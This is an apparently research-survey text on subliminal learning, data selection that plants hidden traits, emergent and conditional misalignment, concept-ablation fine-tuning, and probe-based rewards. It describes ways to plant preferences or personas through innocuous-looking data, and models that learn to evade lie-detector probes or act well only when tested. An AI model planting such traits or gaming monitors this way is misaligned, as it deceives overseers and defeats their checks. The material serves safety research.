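For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, all starting at 0, and training moves the teacher's weights to 3 and 1. On an unrelated input, each model's output is its first weight plus twice its second, so the teacher's output is 5 and the student's is 0. One training step on the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, moves the student's weights to 0.5 and 1. Although the student was trained only on the number 5, the squared distance between the two models' weights falls from 10 to 6.25.

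If the teacher acquired its trait in a single small gradient step, its weight change Δ points in the direction that improves performance on the trait fastest. A small student step that goes partly in the same direction then improves the student's performance on the trait too. When the models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs comes mostly from that difference, so training the student to close the gap need not move it towards the trait.

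The theorem covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the digit experiment through full training. On average, the student's steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve its digit recognition, but 78 per cent of them pointed slightly towards it. When the researchers removed this overlap from every step, the student's accuracy fell from 55 to 10 per cent, though it copied the extra outputs as well as before. This remedy would be hard to apply to an unknown trait, because finding the direction to remove requires labelled examples of the trait.

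Transfer may not require identical starting weights. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found in digit experiments that transfer depends on compatible output layers rather than closely matched starting weights. Feng and colleagues also transmitted preferences through numbers between different base models, but only weakly.

### The same data under different training

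Even with the same data and starting weights, the outcome depends on how developers train the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when they updated all the weights, but 87 per cent of the time when they used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation, which limits how training can change each weight matrix.

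Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did adding more lists. An overseer might expect such penalties to protect the model, since they limit how much it can change. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than many separate adjustments.

Transfer also depends on the choice of model. Morgulis and Hewitt found that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Steering the teacher with a trained feature direction instead produced transfer in all four, even when training updated all the weights.

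### When every example passes inspection

An overseer who read all 25,800 lists would find a valid answer to every prompt. Approving them would not be a labelling error, and judging them further would not reveal the problem. The examples don't rule out a model that continues lists of numbers and has no interest in cats. The student acquires the preference for cats because of how its weights respond to the examples, which the overseer can't learn from the examples alone. The teacher and student don't need a private code, because their shared weights already give the numbers a common effect.

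Testing the student model after training may reveal the preference, but only if the overseer asks suitable questions. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday questions.

### A judge that transmits its preferences

In the number experiments, the teacher writes the training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could transmit a preference just by judging data another model had written. A neutral student wrote five continuations of each list. The judge, a copy of the same model, scored each continuation by how much an instruction to love a particular animal raised the probability the judge assigned to it. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen response and the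 lowest-scoring one became the rejected response.

The researchers trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They then asked both to pick a favourite from five animals. When the judge's animal was the lion, the first student gave it a higher probability than the second did on 96 per cent of questions. The figure was 82 per cent for cats, but only 52 per cent for pandas, which is close to chance.

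The paper describes this channel as carrying one bit per pair, but the judge also chooses which two of the five continuations to use, which raises the maximum to just over four bits. The comparison with swapped labels isolates the label's one bit, because both students train on the same pairs and only the labels differ.

A second round of judging and training increased the effect for all three animals when the students trained only on the preferred continuations, but reduced it for all three when they trained with DPO.

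The main method also requires access to the judge's probabilities, whereas developers usually ask an AI judge to state which response is better. When Magistrali and colleagues simulated this, the instructed judge did not transmit its preference. The first student beat the second on only 34 per cent of questions for pandas, 12 per cent for lions and none for cats, so any effect ran in the wrong direction. When the instructed judge had also acquired its preference through training, the figure was 84 per cent for lions but 2 per cent for cats. These experiments show that labels can carry a hidden preference, but not that ordinary AI judges reliably transmit one.

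### Selecting a hidden lesson from ordinary data

Somebody can also plant a hidden lesson without writing or relabelling anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which picks existing preference pairs that favour a chosen behaviour. An instruction s describes the behaviour, such as "always answer in Spanish". For a prompt p with chosen response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the score is

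w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

P is the probability that a selector model assigns to a response. The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one when it has the instruction, and the second measures the same without it. If the instruction raises the chosen response from twice as likely as the rejected one to three times as likely, the score is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and the student trains on them without the instruction.

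The method relies on an approximate regularity in language models:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a list of roughly 10,000 numbers that represents the instruction, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that represents the prompt and response. Each instruction therefore corresponds to a direction, and the score measures how far a preference pair points in that direction.

Many weak pushes in one direction can add up. Suppose each pair moves the student by 0.02 in the intended direction and by 1 in an unrelated direction, forwards or backwards at random. Someone reading a single pair would notice only the unrelated part. Over 25,000 pairs, the intended pushes add up to 500, while the random ones mostly cancel, typically leaving about 158.

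*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes a test of the method on a public preference dataset. The team kept the top tenth of the pairs and removed any directly related to the target behaviour. To teach a preference for an animal, for example, they removed every pair that mentioned it, and to teach another language they used only English pairs. Students still acquired the preferences and answered in the other language. One student, asked to explain personal budgeting, compared large unexpected bills to an elephant hiding in the bushes. The team also used the method to give students the persona of an evil ruler.

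In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ran a similar test with a one-billion-parameter selector. From 740,000 pairs, the selector chose 25,000 to convey sycophancy and another 25,000 to convey misalignment. They trained five students on each selection: the selector itself and four unrelated models with up to eight billion parameters. The selected pairs increased the intended trait more than randomly chosen pairs did.

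These effects therefore aren't limited to one particular model. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on the method, explain that this would be expected if different models represent prompts and responses similarly. The result also fits the earlier finding that changes in training data have highly correlated effects on small and large models. But transfer also depends on the training procedure, since Feng and colleagues saw none when β, the DPO penalty for moving away from the starting model, was small.

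*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text can also transfer positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between models from different families. According to Feng and colleagues, later work on similar data found that people and AI judges could often identify faint traces of the preference by reading the text. An overseer may therefore be able to find some hidden preferences without knowing which model will be trained on the data.

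### Turning the hidden lesson into words

Hu and colleagues also developed a way to recover a hidden lesson as readable text. If a teacher with an instruction generated the data, then on average no other instruction makes the same model more likely to produce those answers. The overseer can therefore search for the instruction that best explains the data. Their method, SALVE, does this in three steps:

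1. Keep the model's weights fixed and put 128 adjustable vectors where its instruction would normally go. Adjust them by gradient descent until the model is as likely as possible to produce the training data.
2. Ask the model to state its instruction in words.
3. Build the description one sentence at a time. In each round, generate 64 possible continuations, test how well each resulting description explains 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

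The researchers ran this five times on each of four sets of 10,000 number lists, and 18 of the 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. One instruction recovered from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Another language model, given examples from the data and the scores of earlier guesses, never named the animal in 20 attempts. Several other search methods found instructions that fitted the data better than an empty instruction, but those instructions were gibberish.

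An overseer could read a few recovered descriptions instead of 10,000 lists, and wouldn't need to know which trait to look for. They would need the training data and a model they can compute gradients through, but not the teacher's instruction. For the number lists, the researchers used the same model to generate the data and to recover the instruction. For the selected preference pairs, the method also worked with models other than the one that selected the pairs. At least one of three attempts usually gave a description from which an AI auditor could often identify the trait, while random pairs almost always gave generic descriptions.

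SALVE also recovered the animal from data that barely changed the student. Two Llama models showed little effect under standard training, but acquired preferences when the researchers added 16 tokens to their instructions or trained only the layer that converts tokens into vectors. An overseer who finds a dataset harmless under one training procedure therefore can't assume it will be harmless under another.

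The recovered text can be misleading. One description of the sycophancy data digressed into a warning about carbohydrates, and those from Qwen sometimes switched into Chinese. A single instruction may also capture only the strongest effect of a dataset that teaches several things. The mathematical argument assumes unlimited, unfiltered answers from an instructed teacher, and Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a hidden lesson. If SALVE returns a generic description of an ordinary dataset, the overseer can't conclude that the data teaches nothing unintended.

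## Choosing between two rules that fit every training label

Labels can fail to determine what a model learns even when, unlike in subliminal learning, an overseer can read all the relevant signals in the data. Suppose an overseer wants a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and every waterbird in the training images is on water and every landbird is on land. The model could fit every label by using either the bird or the background.

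| Bird | Background | Label if the model goes by the bird | Label if it goes by the background | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | waterbird | waterbird | Yes |
| Landbird | Land | landbird | landbird | Yes |
| Waterbird | Land | waterbird | landbird | No |
| Landbird | Water | landbird | waterbird | No |

Both rules label every training image correctly, so both stay in the version space no matter how many more images of these two kinds the overseer adds. The pool contains no teaching set, and the bounds on teaching examples don't apply because they assume a pool that includes every case that matters. One labelled image of a waterbird on land would eliminate the background rule, at least for a learner that never contradicts an example.

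Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a dataset like this with 2,066 training images and used it to train DINOv2, an image model. They tested the model on all four combinations of bird and background, and it was right only 51.6 per cent of the time on its worst combination.

Which of two such rules a model learns can vary from one training run to the next. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), researchers took five pretrained copies of the language model BERT and trained each one 20 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The resulting models varied widely with the random seed in how much they relied on shortcuts, such as the number of words the sentences shared.

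### Removing a concept while the model trains

An overseer who can't get examples from the last two rows of the table can try to change the learner instead. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, introduced a way to do this without changing the training data. They developed it further in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, has three steps:

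1. Find directions in the model's activations on either the training data or a fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts. The tool is either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.
2. Have a person or a language model work out what each direction represents, and mark the unwanted ones.
3. Train the model on the original data while removing the marked directions from its activations.

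If v is an unwanted direction of length 1, the third step replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (5, 5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 7, and subtracting 7v from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Two activations that differ only along v become identical, so the later layers can't use that difference to fit the labels. The gradient passed back through this step has no component along v either, so training doesn't push the earlier layers to express more of the concept there. To remove several directions at right angles to one another, the method subtracts the component along each.

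Preventative steering and inoculation prompting do the opposite and supply the unwanted trait during training.

### Pronouns and paired questions

The researchers first tested CAFT on two tasks in which an unwanted cue agreed with the right answer in all the training data. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence, and in training that pronoun always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, on topics such as sport and sentiment, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them.

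The researchers then reversed the cue, so that a model relying on it would choose the wrong answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero in some cases. A confused model would have scored about as well as guessing, so these models had clearly learned the cue. With CAFT, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent in some cases.

On the pronoun task, Casademunt and colleagues report that removing sparse autoencoder features eliminated the model's reliance on stereotypes. On the paired questions, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 combinations of topics. One failure involved telling a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns. The researchers struggled to find separate features for such closely related concepts, so they had no suitable feature to remove.

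### Insecure code and general malice

The third task involved emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In another example, from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, and it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

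Here too, at least two rules fit the data. A model could write insecure code and otherwise behave normally, or it could act like a malicious character in every situation. Both rules fit because the training set contains only programming requests, and a model following either rule would answer those with insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence that models learn something like the second rule. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that became more active after the harmful training. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made such answers less common. They suggest that the model learned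 to represent such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers in one area strengthened the whole character.

How the data presents the task also matters. In Betley and colleagues' original tests, training on the same insecure code produced no broad misalignment when the user had given a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a correlation created by how people produced the dataset. Every answer shows both the coding task and the apparent intentions of whoever wrote the code, and the model learns both.

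The CAFT team removed directions that were active on text about topics such as crime, violence and secrets, then trained two models on the unmodified insecure code. Removing principal components cut misaligned answers 18-fold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The ICML abstract gives the overall reduction as tenfold. Removing sparse autoencoder features worked less well than removing principal components on this task, but better on the other two.

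Two controls suggest that the choice of concepts matters. Models trained with CAFT were much less misaligned than models that were trained on fewer insecure examples and wrote insecure code equally often, so CAFT did more than limit how much the model learned. Removing directions that people had judged unwanted also reduced misalignment more than removing random directions or the most prominent ones. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a medical prediction model. Blocking features related to mortality made its predictions worse, while blocking the same number of features related to data artefacts improved them.

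The table gives the results Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list for the Qwen model. The task was to write insecure code, so a high figure in the last column means the model learned what the data was meant to teach.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
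| CAFT with sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

These figures suggest that CAFT made the model somewhat worse at the task, whereas *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports no loss. The first row probably comes from a separate run, which would explain why the reduction here is eightfold rather than 18-fold. Small differences between the rows may therefore not mean much.

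### How a removed concept can return

CAFT blocks particular directions, but a model may be able to represent the same concept in another way. Fel and colleagues observed this with the birds. They estimated the direction for the background from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, by averaging the difference between the two images. They then penalised the model for changing its answer when its activations moved along that direction, rather than removing the direction. When they kept the direction fixed during training, the model began to represent the background along a different one. Recalculating the direction every 100 steps corrected for this, and penalties at the last layer then raised accuracy on the worst combination from 51.6 per cent to between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

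They also tried removing the background at a middle layer with LEACE, a method that makes the average activations for land and water identical. A linear probe then did little better than chance at that layer, but a nonlinear one could still identify the background almost perfectly. Two layers later, linear probes could read it again. An overseer who checks only whether a linear probe fails may therefore wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the background.

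Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar recovery in the insecure-code model. They found a direction by comparing activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then stopped training from changing the weights along it. The model gave misaligned answers 0.6 per cent of the time after one pass through the data, but 3.3 per cent after two.

Their own method, GRASP, was more reliable and doesn't need labelled answers to find the direction. They train the model once in the ordinary way and find the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix. This pattern consists of an input direction v and an output direction u. They then start again from the original model and remove the pattern from every gradient G:

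G′ = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

The model can still use whatever it already represented along these directions, but training can't make it rely on them more. After three passes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and wrote insecure code 92.3 per cent of the time.

GRASP assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task pushes them in many different ones. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the agreement between the pattern they find and the true one is at least

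1 − 2R/√r

where 1 is perfect agreement, R is the strength of the task's signal relative to the trait's, and r is the number of independent directions over which the task is spread. If the trait's signal is five times as strong as the task's and the task has 16 directions, the agreement is at least 0.9. If the task's signal is twice as strong as the trait's, the bound falls to zero and guarantees nothing. The strongest pattern might then be part of the task, so the overseer still has to decide whether it is something to remove.

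A separate test of CAFT was less encouraging. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations towards that subject even on unrelated text. CAFT had only a limited effect on this shift, while adding 4,000 ordinary, unrelated documents to 40,000 narrow ones reduced it considerably. With the added documents, however, one model also learned the intended material less well.

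### Judging concepts instead of examples

None of these methods requires the overseer to relabel the training data, but CAFT requires somebody to judge which directions are unwanted. Wang and colleagues' search gives an idea of how many judgements this might take. They started with 2.1 million features, kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and tested each one by steering the model and having another model grade its answers. This left ten features, and interpreting ten features is far less work than reviewing 6,000 training examples.

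Judging a concept takes longer than judging an example, though, because the overseer has to read several passages that activate the feature. If we assume 20 passages per feature, ten features require reading 200 passages. The search also used 44 prompts that might bring out the misalignment, so the researchers already knew what they were looking for. When they ranked the features using only the training data, the most important ones were still among the top 100. An overseer who didn't know what had gone wrong might therefore have to interpret 100 features, which means reading 2,000 passages at 20 passages each.

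These judgements are more worthwhile if the overseer can reuse them. The feature for questionable characters was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, whether the training data concerned code, health or cars. But they were all versions of the same base model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that an overseer would have to interpret the features of each new model separately, and that CAFT's effect on emergent misalignment had been shown in only two models. It recommends stopping training early as a simpler first defence.

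In the bird experiment, Fel and colleagues needed 128 images to find the background direction. They had to know the background in each image but not the species. Half of the images showed a bird on the wrong background, and the training set had no such images. An overseer who also knew the species could have added those 64 images to the training data. Knowing the model's internals therefore saved at most 64 species labels, and the overseer still had to obtain the unusual images.

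### Repair with a few hundred examples

An overseer may need very few examples that separate the two rules. Wang and colleagues further trained a version of GPT-4o, already trained on insecure code, on secure code. OpenAI reports that misaligned answers fell to zero after 30 steps, or 120 examples. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned after 35 steps. Their ICLR 2026 abstract gives the number of examples needed as a few hundred. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

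For a single model with a known problem, producing 120 examples is probably less work than finding and interpreting features. The CAFT paper accepts that demonstrations of good behaviour are likely to work better against emergent misalignment, and presents its method for cases where such data isn't available. The comparison changes if an overseer has to repair many models. If nine fine-tuned versions of a model each needed 120 examples, the overseer would need 1,080, but could use one set of interpreted features for all nine.

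Adding good examples during the harmful training also helps. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,400 examples of bad code or bad advice and mixed in about 270 ordinary examples, or 5 per cent more data (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). Randomly chosen ordinary examples reduced misaligned answers by an average of about 87 per cent across four subjects.

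Carefully chosen examples reduced them by 94 per cent. The researchers chose the examples by comparing how well an aligned model and several misaligned ones predicted each good answer. The score was the difference between their losses divided by the aligned model's loss, so losses of 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1 for the aligned one would give 0.5. A misaligned model would be unlikely to give an answer with a high score, so that answer helps to separate the two rules. The overseer doesn't have to interpret any features, but does need misaligned models for comparison. These can be trained on other subjects.

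The same treatment can work on accidental cues in ordinary training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces why models trained on the public Tülu 3 dataset tended to add "i hope it is correct" to answers to two-part maths questions. The phrase appeared in many of the dataset's answers to such questions. Models trained without those answers never used it, and adding similar questions whose answers lacked the phrase changed how often models used it. Once someone notices such a phrase, they can use a text search to find the examples to change.

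### When nobody knows which examples are missing

Additional examples eliminate only the wrong rules they contradict. After training on secure code or ordinary conversation, a model could still follow a third rule, to behave well except when a prompt resembles the original bad data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found several models that behaved this way. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed in the system prompt to format them as a Python string.

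The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the good and bad data. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of the time with the Python instruction. They also trained it on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It then answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

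The good data lacked examples that would have separated normal behaviour from this narrower rule. An overseer could add examples about fishing trips, but only after thinking of that case. Dubiński and colleagues tested mixing, retraining and inoculation prompting, but not CAFT, so their results don't show whether removing a concept during training would avoid the problem.

Sometimes an overseer cannot collect the examples that would separate the two rules, even when they know they need them, as with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. CAFT could in principle help, because the overseer can look for unwanted concepts using only the training data. But CAFT only prevents the model from using the directions the overseer has marked. It doesn't make the model adopt the intended rule, so the model may learn another unwanted rule that nobody has considered. In all three of CAFT's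 test tasks, the researchers knew in advance which mistake to expect.

An overseer may also be able to tell from a model's internals that separating examples are needed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature for questionable characters became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although tests still found no misaligned answers. An overseer who saw that increase could add good examples before any failure appeared. But the researchers chose this feature because it controlled a kind of misalignment they already knew about, and it might not respond to a different kind.

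## Rewarding a model from its own internal features

An overseer can also use a model's features to score its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, or reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but checking a biography takes a person or a language model that can search the web. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead took the scores from probes on the model's own activations, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They used it to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up) in Google's Gemma 3 12B.

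### From a doubtful claim to a reward

Gemma first writes a long answer to a factual question. The method then has four steps:

1. One probe goes through the answer token by token and marks each factual claim, such as a name or a date.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
3. In a separate prompt, the researchers ask Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim, and to write a short passage that does so. Gemma makes 32 attempts for each claim.
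4. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the retractions. Each estimates the probability that the attempt has resolved the error.

The original Gemma also checks each attempt's wording. An illegible attempt earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0. A specific correction earns the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers multiply the rewards for retractions by 0.65, then adjust them further to hold the ratio at about 40 retractions to 60 corrections. Before that further adjustment, a correction with an estimate of 0.8 earns 0.8, and a retraction with the same estimate earns 0.52.

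About one flagged claim per answer was true. The original model kept 38 per cent of these claims, but the trained model kept none, probably because the rules give no positive reward for keeping a claim.

The method relies on Gemma's activations containing information that Gemma doesn't use when asked directly. In one test, the researchers generated 256 attempts to resolve each false claim that the probes had detected. Choosing among the attempts with Gemma's own ratings resolved 22 per cent of the errors, while choosing with the probes resolved 34 per cent. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it hallucinate more.

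### What the probes saved

The labels used to train the probes came from a more expensive judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Gemini checked nearly five million claims from 76,849 of Gemma's answers, twice each, and found 23 per cent unsupported. It then graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract the unsupported claims. The training data included about 4.7 million claims, 489,260 graded corrections and 138,498 graded retractions. People checked a sample of just over 500. Prasad and colleagues don't report how the probes' accuracy changed with the number of labels, so far fewer might have been enough.

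The first 300 training steps required about 9.8 million scores. Scoring them with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, at $35 per thousand searches. Running the probes took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs and cost $3,818, about 90 times less.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. At the same price per search, grading the roughly 659,000 attempts used to train and validate the two reward probes would have cost about $23,000. Including that sum reduces the saving on a first run from 90-fold to about 13-fold. The lower figure still excludes the cost of checking the original claims, which was probably higher, because a run rewarded by Gemini would also have needed the probes that find false claims. The saving grows if the overseer reuses the probes for further training.

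Each of Gemini's judgements on an attempt produced about 15 rewards. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning directly on the graded attempts. With the probes still monitoring its answers, the fine-tuned model produced 39 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original, more than 15 percentage points short of RLFR's reduction. Without the monitoring, it hallucinated as often as the original. They evaluated only one such run, but the result suggests that the same judgements can improve a model more when a probe extends them to new attempts.

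### What the 58 per cent fall measures

The headline result, a 58 per cent fall in hallucinations, is for the trained model and the probes working together. While the model writes, the probes flag doubtful claims, and the system inserts the best of 32 corrections or retractions into the text before the model continues. The detailed results in the table are averages over three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
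|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the errors these resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first ten points measure what the model learned to do without help. They are a side effect, since training rewarded corrections and retractions rather than the original answers. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not achieve this by saying less.

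The 35 points come from how inserted text affects the text after it. A model that has just corrected a date is less likely to base further claims on the wrong one, and may become more careful in general. The model made about 59 claims per answer with the insertions. Much of the insertions' effect requires no training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, reports that insertions alone reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by 24.9 per cent.

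The last 13 points are a net figure. The probes flagged 5.4 of the 9.6 false claims in an average answer, and the model resolved 3.1, but it also spoiled 0.9 true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged.

With the same monitoring and insertions, the untrained model's total reduction was about 31 per cent. Training therefore accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 points, including a small gain from choosing among 32 attempts. The other 31 come from attaching the probes to the untrained model. All these figures depend on Gemini, which both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model that learns to reproduce Gemini's errors appears to improve.

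### Why a probe may need few labels

Prasad and colleagues argue that probes can learn from relatively few labels. The usual alternative is a reward model, a full language model trained to predict the overseer's scores. It can learn a huge variety of rules that fit the labels but go wrong elsewhere. A probe can learn only simple rules about features that the model being trained already has, so there are fewer wrong rules to eliminate. A smaller hypothesis class also lowers the quizzing bound.

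If the overseer knows which direction in the activations tracks a concept, the probe only has to learn a threshold along it. That threshold has a VC dimension of 1, so learning it with an acceptable error of 5 per cent takes on the order of 20 labels. If the overseer doesn't know the direction and the activations contain 4,000 numbers, a linear probe has a VC dimension of 4,001, and the estimate rises to about 80,000 labels.

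A linear probe can need far fewer labels than this if the model already separates the two classes clearly. If every activation has a length of at most R and lies at least γ from the boundary, standard theory replaces the VC dimension with about (R/γ)². When γ is a fifth of R, (R/γ)² is 25, and the estimate falls to about 500 labels. The number of labels needed therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining as well as on the simplicity of the probe.

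In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how probes on Gemma 3 27B improved as the number of training examples rose from 10 to 590. Language models wrote the examples. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that followed the user's instructions. The table shows how many examples typically produced half of the total improvement.

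| What the probe detects | All kinds of conversation mixed | Only the kind being tested |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 22 | about 7 |
| Harmful replies | 22 | about 7 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 164 | about 11 |

Each kind of conversation is about equally easy for a probe to learn by itself, but what probes learn carries over better between some kinds than others. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on one kind of high-stakes situation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instructions it was 0.80, because a probe that recognises an unjustified refusal may not recognise a reply that contradicts its source. How much a silent teacher saved likewise depended on how much the candidate learners' mistakes overlapped.

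These results don't show how many labels RLFR needed, because its questions covered fields as different as law, medicine and biography, and its probes are more complex than linear ones. The correction probe has several million parameters, though that is still far fewer than a 12-billion-parameter reward model has.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training against probes more directly with preference training. The researchers used the same pairs of harmful and harmless responses to train Mistral 7B to be less harmful, either by fitting probes to the pairs and training against them or by using DPO. Training against probes gave a better balance of safety and general ability with few pairs, and DPO matched it only with 5,000 pairs.

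### How a model can satisfy the probe

A probe that works before training may stop working once training uses its scores to reward the model. Suppose a model stores two numbers in different places, and both are 1 when it lies and 0 when it is honest. The probe reads only the first. Training can lower the probe's score by always setting the first number to 0, while later layers use the second and the model lies as before. The overseer still has a dishonest model and can no longer use the probe to detect its lies.

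The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* warned Goodfire that training against an interpretability technique eventually makes the technique less reliable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called such training "the most forbidden technique".

To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the trained model's text, so changing the trained model's activations can't raise the reward unless it also changes the text. The training gradient doesn't pass through the probes, so it contains no direct information about how to exploit them.

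Two results support this safeguard. The trained model's corrections and retractions had improved according to Gemini, which did not supply the rewards. The probes also remained useful on the trained model's activations. When the researchers used them to choose the best of 32 attempts, the chosen attempts resolved 55 per cent of the errors the probes had caught, whether the activations came from the trained model or the frozen one. Goodfire concludes that it was easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

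Even with this safeguard, the model could still learn to produce false text that the frozen copy's features mark as true. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with more training.

### Tests of whether probes survive training

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows that a frozen copy of the model may not be enough. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on the original model's activations, using 5 per cent of a set of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, and then used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, to represent human raters who prefer a lie if they don't notice it.

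If the detector catches half of all lies, a random lie gets an average reward of 0.5, less than the truth. But a model that learns which lies escape detection can get 2 every time. Reinforcement learning makes this possible because the model tries its own answers during training. In some reinforcement learning runs, the models gave deceptive answers more than 85 per cent of the time. They became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if the penalty for moving away from the starting model was high enough. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

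RLFR creates less pressure to deceive, because its rewards don't favour false claims over true ones. But it still uses reinforcement learning, so a model could similarly discover errors that the probes miss.

Preference training also did little damage to probes in Wehner and Fritz (2025), *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They fitted a probe on 500 responses from a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, used it to pick the most and least toxic of five responses to each prompt, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Toxic responses fell from 23 to 14 per cent. Choosing the pairs with an ordinary text classifier reduced them further, to 11 per cent, but made toxicity harder to read from the activations. New probes fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.93 when a probe had chosen the pairs and 0.77 when the classifier had. Each figure comes from a single noisy run.

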